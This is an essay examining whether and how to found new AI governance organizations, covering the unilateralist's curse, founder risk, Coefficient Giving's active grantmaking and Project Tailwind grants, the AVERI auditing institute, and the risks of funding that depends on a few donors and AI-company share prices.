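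The essay argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform and that history is full of valuable acts by dissenters such as Harriet Tubman. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have improved history, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a difficult case. But they reply that people may be more likely to remember unilateral actions that turned out well than those that turned out badly.

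Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the curse matters most where society has no later safeguards, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He thought future AI belonged in all of these categories. Drug research has such safeguards, so a researcher can advance a promising but doubtful molecule because later trials exist to catch the side effects. Markets similarly benefit from overconfident entrepreneurs, most of whom fail. Armstrong therefore considers the curse a fair warning to an individual entrepreneur, but he doesn't think it shows that entrepreneurship is bad.

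The same test can distinguish between a governance organization's activities. A mistaken report usually has to get past skeptical officials and rival analysts before it affects a law. A media campaign or disruptive protest needs nobody's approval and can do harm within a day. The curse therefore gives founders good reason to consult other groups before they campaign, but little reason to avoid research.

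### How much risk should a founder take?

Investors in ordinary startups like bold founders because an investor can lose only their stake but may earn it back many times over. A commenter named Cleo told Kidd that this reasoning fails in AI safety, where the possible harm and benefit are both unlimited, and that founders should therefore be risk-averse.

Suppose a funder backs ten projects that cost one unit each. If one produces a benefit of 30 units and the rest achieve nothing, the net gain is 20 units. If one of the other nine instead does 40 units of harm, the result is a net loss of 20 units. Backing a hundred projects of the same kind would make the loss larger and more certain.

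Founders also can't spread their risk across many projects as funders can. A funder with twenty unrelated grants, each with a 10% chance of success, has an 88% chance of at least one success. Each founder has a 10% chance, and may spend years finding out whether the organization will succeed. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible may reasonably accept those odds, but a funder's comfort with them isn't a good enough reason to.

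Kidd replied that most AI safety startups would find it relatively hard to do serious harm, because so much of the economy is already pushing AI forward. He named a new frontier AI company and a "toxic advocacy org" as exceptions.

Other people in the field think such harm has already happened. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade. One of Kidd's commenters helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, recruit at workshops from 2018 to 2020. The participant this commenter most obviously influenced later left an unrelated job to work on capabilities at OpenAI. Kidd answered that only about 2% of MATS alumni do capabilities work at leading AI companies.

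For governance, the bigger problem with Kidd's reply is that he makes an exception for advocacy groups, which are one of the main kinds of governance organization. The economic pressure behind AI does not limit the political damage these groups can do.

Kidd and Leicht drew nearly opposite lessons from the Senate's 2025 rejection of a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Kidd saw the unlikely coalition against it, which ranged from the conservative activist Steve Bannon to child-safety groups, as a sign of growing public interest that founders could steer. Leicht thought the coalition succeeded because senators believed the public opposition was genuine, and that supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed that opposition as manufactured if AI safety funders had organized it beforehand.

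Leicht also expected opponents to blame research groups for the behavior of protesters, especially where both receive money from the same donors. Research on other movements suggests that radicals can help moderates, but he noted that this happens only if people see the two as clearly separate. At about the time of Kidd's post, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by a member of the protest group Stop AI, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Stop AI and another protest group, PauseAI, both condemned violence. The incident shows how people could come to associate policy groups with protesters, but not that any policy group has lost influence as a result.

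Avoiding popular campaigns also has a downside. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues, against Leicht, that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Leicht's warning is a forecast, and his nearest precedent is the harm to AI safety's reputation after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive who had funded work in the field. That was a financial scandal, so it is weak evidence of how legislators would react to an unpopular protest.

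Expertise may lower the risk. Nanda couldn't easily think of a successful AI safety organization without at least one highly experienced cofounder. Kidd thought founders in advocacy might do best to learn on the job, since they don't need research skills. A commenter objected that advocates still have to understand what they are advocating and why.

Leicht would still welcome some new advocacy groups, preferably narrow ones that can credibly speak for a particular set of people. His model is Encode, a youth group that has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material, and he suggested that similar groups could represent workers or artists. Open Philanthropy's RFP had also favored a narrow focus, but Leicht's reasons were political. He thinks a single-issue group is harder for others to take over, and its mistakes are less likely to discredit everyone else.

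## December 2025 to late 2026: Funders search for founders

In December 2025, while the RFP was still open, Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy lead, Luke Muehlhauser, argued that probably no significant project was working on most activities that would help the world cope with very powerful AI. He blamed the gaps mainly on a lack of promising applications, and said other funders had noticed the same shortage.

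Several of his examples were governance work. He wanted policy development, advice and advocacy in important countries that the field had neglected, and people to write and promote better model specifications, which set out how a company's AI should behave. He also listed better ways for companies and countries to de-escalate a crisis, a fuller system for reporting AI incidents, and technology for checking whether states are complying with an AI treaty. His other examples were technical, such as software to help companies detect and block the theft of their models.

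### Active grantmaking

Muehlhauser's remedy was active grantmaking. Staff define a project or organization that would fill an important gap and headhunt a suitable founder. They then persuade that person to accept funding and build the organization, reshaping the plan around the founder's strengths and views. Muehlhauser thought this had worked very well several times, but it takes far more staff time than assessing applications and renewals. He was hiring recruiters to do more of it.

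Karnofsky had wanted founders to start with conviction. In active grantmaking, the funder first identifies a gap, and the founder has to develop that conviction while being recruited or later. Letting founders reshape the plan should help, because people work harder for an idea that is partly theirs. But a generous offer can also attract someone who likes the salary and status more than the project, and who may not stay for the years the work takes.

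A large funder can see gaps and duplicated work that a newcomer would miss. But ten policy groups that grow out of one funding team's list may all share that team's mistakes.

In May 2026, after the RFP had closed, Muehlhauser still saw dozens of projects that somebody needed to start, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialized outside auditors.

### Project Tailwind

Around early September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened the search to the public with Project Tailwind, a call for founders of AI safety initiatives. The announcement, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), gives two main reasons for hurrying. Very powerful AI might arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donations might arrive too. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than the same amount in two years.

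Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding had already grown from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. None of the three categories is governance, although fieldbuilding includes some training for policy careers.

Tailwind also covers AI safety as a whole, but the institutions it uses as models are largely governance bodies. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and incident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors. Besides the public call, Coefficient Giving is using talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder.

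Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* introduces a list of initiatives the funder wants to see, each backed by a grantmaker who has thought about the problem. Existing teams may apply to work on them, and founders may propose something else. Coefficient Giving expects the best founders to "bring their own conviction", so it still applies Karnofsky's test, but as a preference.

Coefficient Giving is looking for ambitious people who move quickly, set priorities ruthlessly and can build excellent teams. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists useful backgrounds, including machine learning research, security-critical engineering, auditing, founding or scaling an organization, spotting talent, and explaining things well to both technical and general audiences. The list doesn't mention experience in government, law or diplomacy. People with those backgrounds aren't excluded, but a former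 legislative aide could reasonably conclude that Coefficient Giving is looking for someone else.

Founders can apply for three sizes of grant:

| Grant | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch and expand an organization |
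| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | None stated | Set up an organization with an exceptional team, or expand a proven one |

The four-person organization in the earlier sample budget cost $750,000 a year, or about $1.1 million over eighteen months, so a pre-seed grant could pay for the whole team while it worked out whether its idea was good. At the same cost per person, a seed grant of $20 million over three years would support about 35 people. Open Philanthropy had told new organizations in its RFP to start with one focused project, but Tailwind will consider funding something much larger from the start.

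The process could be very fast. Coefficient Giving may invite strong candidates straight to a short pitch meeting, and it aims to decide and pay soon afterwards. Shortly before the launch, it approved $10 million for a mathematician's AI safety institute twelve days after the first conversation. It automatically filters out submissions that its systems flag as AI-generated. It also doesn't expect to answer every submission, so a rejected founder may learn even less than under the RFP.

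It is too early to judge Tailwind by its organizations, because anyone who won a pre-seed grant in the first weeks would still have been testing their idea in December 2026.

### When Coefficient Giving advises against founding

Coefficient Giving advises people to take a job on an important team if they can't commit considerable time over several years to founding an organization. It also thinks some projects belong inside an existing organization, which may have expertise, relationships, a reputation or scarce resources that a new one would lack. The existing organization may also do the work better because it is larger.

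Before starting an organization, founders should talk to people who may already be working on the problem, and a pre-seed grant can pay for the time this takes. If they decide to join forces, they can ask for money to start a new team at the existing organization. Founders who still go ahead alone will at least have met the people whose support they need. This is especially useful in policy work, where two groups that bring a congressional office conflicting drafts can hurt each other's chances.

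### Can money and recruiters supply experience?

The experience a policy founder needs depends on the work. Someone advising a neglected country's government has to know which ministry decides and whom its officials trust. A treaty verification project needs an engineer who understands chips and someone who knows what negotiators will accept. CAIP's trouble with funders shows the risk of learning politics on the job.

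Higher pay can bring such people in. Coefficient Giving wants founders to pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries, and says a candidate's worries about pay are usually solvable. Recruiters can reach officials and lawyers who would never see a call for proposals. They can also pair a founder who has the contacts with one who knows the technology. But nobody can buy ten years of working relationships, and many of the people who have them are already doing useful work.

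New programs can find people who want to found something. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes the launch of a two-week program in San Francisco for people looking for cofounders. The program received five sign-ups in the first two days, three of them spam. A few days later the organizers had 30 participants they considered excellent and were turning others away. But a team that recruits and vets 30 people in less than a week can't learn much about how those people would run an organization.

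Recruiting someone means losing the work they would otherwise have done. Suppose a new organization has a 30% chance of a result worth 10 and otherwise achieves nothing, so it is worth 3 on average. Founding it is better than staying in a job worth 2, but not one worth 4. The person in the better job would need a 40% chance of success for founding to be worth as much as staying.

Suppose a funder recruits ten people from jobs worth 4 units each. On average, three of them succeed and produce 30 units, while the field loses 40 units of work at their old employers. The funder could point to three thriving organizations and still have made the field worse off. Its staff would easily see the successes but would have trouble seeing the lost work, such as unwritten reports and missed training for junior analysts.

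Two things could change that result. If experience raised the chance of success to 50%, each founding would be worth 5 units, and the gains from the moves would exceed the losses. If each employer found a replacement who did three-quarters of the old work, each departure would lose only 1 unit. But a good replacement for a senior policy expert usually leaves a similar job elsewhere, so the loss may only move to another organization.

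Coefficient Giving thinks many people, especially staff at leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. These staff know how the companies work, and their leaving doesn't directly take anyone away from governance organizations. But they may know much less about how a bill becomes law. They also give up whatever influence they had over their employer's safety practices, which is hard for outsiders to value.

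### Are grantmakers even scarcer?

Coefficient Giving tells founders that talent is the bottleneck, but it describes its own work as limited by staff time. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were doing AI safety grantmaking and that their combined giving would soon exceed $1 billion a year. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer person, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

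80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* likewise warns that much of the new money might take years to spend. It discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' primary funder and the author's former employer. All of these claims come from people encouraging others to become grantmakers, or from organizations close to them.

One commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal asked why money should go unspent. The commenter could name five established organizations that could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that another fund hires temporary grantmakers who distribute millions after a month or two of investigation. Muehlhauser replied that some groups were deliberately looking for other donors, and some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Others were waiting for his team to evaluate them, either because it hadn't reached them yet or because they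 had received a grant recently and it couldn't reassess every group every few months. He added that the other fund mostly responds to applications, while his team has to work out what is missing and find someone to build it.

His reply partly answers the objection, since a shortage of grantmakers explains only some of these funding gaps. But the shortages of grantmakers and founders affect different kinds of spending. At $750,000 each, $30 million would fund forty small organizations for a year, and no grantmaker is likely to find forty good founders in that time. Such sums are much easier to spend on renewals. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and over $70 million over two years for the technical lab Redwood Research. More grantmakers would speed up grants like these, but new policy organizations also need founders.

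Founders and senior grantmakers also tend to be the same sort of people. Muehlhauser has hired generalists straight out of university and says they were soon directing a lot of grant money, but he can hire only so many without more experienced managers. An experienced policy manager could take one of those roles, run a new organization, or stay in their current job, and each choice leaves a position open elsewhere.

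### AVERI: a founder with experience

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched publicly in January 2026. Its founder, Miles Brundage, has the kind of background funders are looking for. He had led the policy research and AGI readiness teams at OpenAI, where he worked on how prepared the world was for AI that matches human abilities. Before that, he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at a research agency of the US Department of Energy, according to IFP's *Miles Brundage*.

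AVERI is a nonprofit think tank that focuses on outside audits of the most advanced AI. Its goal, according to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*, is to make these audits "effective and universal". Auditors would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. AVERI launched with a long paper, written with coauthors from dozens of organizations, that describes how this could work and proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits.

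AVERI's plan doesn't depend entirely on legislation. The Decoder reports that business customers and insurers could push developers toward audits by demanding them. This gives AVERI a chance of earlier feedback than most policy groups get, because it can see whether insurers ask for audits. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors became more prominent in plans to control advanced AI during 2026, though the systems were changing faster than the methods for testing them. Auditors' growing prominence had many causes, so AVERI can't take much credit for it.

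AVERI had raised $7.5 million at its launch toward a target of $13 million, meant to pay for 14 staff for two years. AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, a summary of a Fortune article, names Coefficient Giving among the donors. The target is about $464,000 per person per year, nearly three times what CAIP spent, although it may cover more than salaries and overheads. If spending were even, the $7.5 million would last about fourteen months.

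AVERI's staff include Patricia Paskov, who led a section of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. She and Brundage also mentor researchers in Kidd's program, according to MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*, so AVERI has begun to train people as well as hire them.

An organization that promotes audits of AI companies has to be careful about whose money it takes. AVERI accepts free use of the leading developers' models but not their money, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Its donors include employees of AI companies, who Brundage says "know where the bodies are buried". Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, could profit if audits became standard. Critics will look for these ties, even though they don't make AVERI's research wrong.

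AVERI meets almost every condition that earlier advisers set, including long experience, a focused mission and a gap that the founder knew firsthand. It is weak evidence on whether active grantmaking can persuade an official who is happy in their job to become a founder, because Brundage had left OpenAI before he cofounded it.

### Few donors, and shares in AI companies

According to a rough public tally of AI safety funding made in mid-2026, Coefficient Giving provided a little over 70% of the money in 2025 and would provide more than half of about $1.8 billion in 2026. The estimates count some money twice and cover technical research as well as governance. Even so, most new governance organizations will probably depend on Coefficient Giving or one of a few other large donors.

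Much of that money also depends on the value of AI companies. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven cofounders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much will go to AI governance. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving with his wife, Cari Tuna, invested in Anthropic early. In 2025 the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit so they would not profit personally.

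Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then rise and fall with the companies' own valuations.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that the AI model Claude had estimated a 10% chance, and said their own guess would be higher, if anything. Another thought such a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

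After an 80% fall, the cofounders' $112 billion would still be worth about $22 billion. Groups that had hired to match boom-time funding would be in the most danger. A policy group with one large donor and 35 staff might have to lay off most of them halfway through work on a bill that was still needed. A founder can reduce this danger by hiring more slowly than the grant allows and keeping a reserve, but that is hard to reconcile with a funder's wish for speed.

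This funding also creates a conflict of interest, because a strict law could lower the value of the shares that pay for the groups proposing it. Moving the shares into a nonprofit removes the donors' personal gain, but the nonprofit's budget still depends on their price.

Political opponents have already attacked the concentration of donors. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a moratorium. Fortune (2025) reported that she traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, and puts the total at more than $1 billion. Leicht had warned that opponents would make this kind of charge.

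The funders' own figures confirm Weiss-Blatt's claim that a small circle of donors has paid for much of the field. But a map of grants can't show that the donors dictated what the groups concluded, or that the groups caused the public's distrust of AI. People also distrust AI because they fear for their jobs or their children. A funding total for all work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, also includes research unrelated to lobbying.

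The funders reply that they would welcome other funders. Berger said in July 2026 that he did not expect Coefficient Giving to be "overwhelmingly dominant" as the field grew, according to Pollard. Muehlhauser acknowledged that some grantees want a wider range of donors and that money from elsewhere is harder to find. His team also advises dozens of other funders, some with billions to give. That advice brings more money to good projects, but a founder whose donors all follow it may lose them all at once.

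Some calls now come from other funders. In 2026 Astralis Foundation, with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million through its call *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the deadline was 23 October. The topic is close to the first gap on Muehlhauser's list. The call gave founders another set of grantmakers to apply to, though its budget was about one percent of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI that year.
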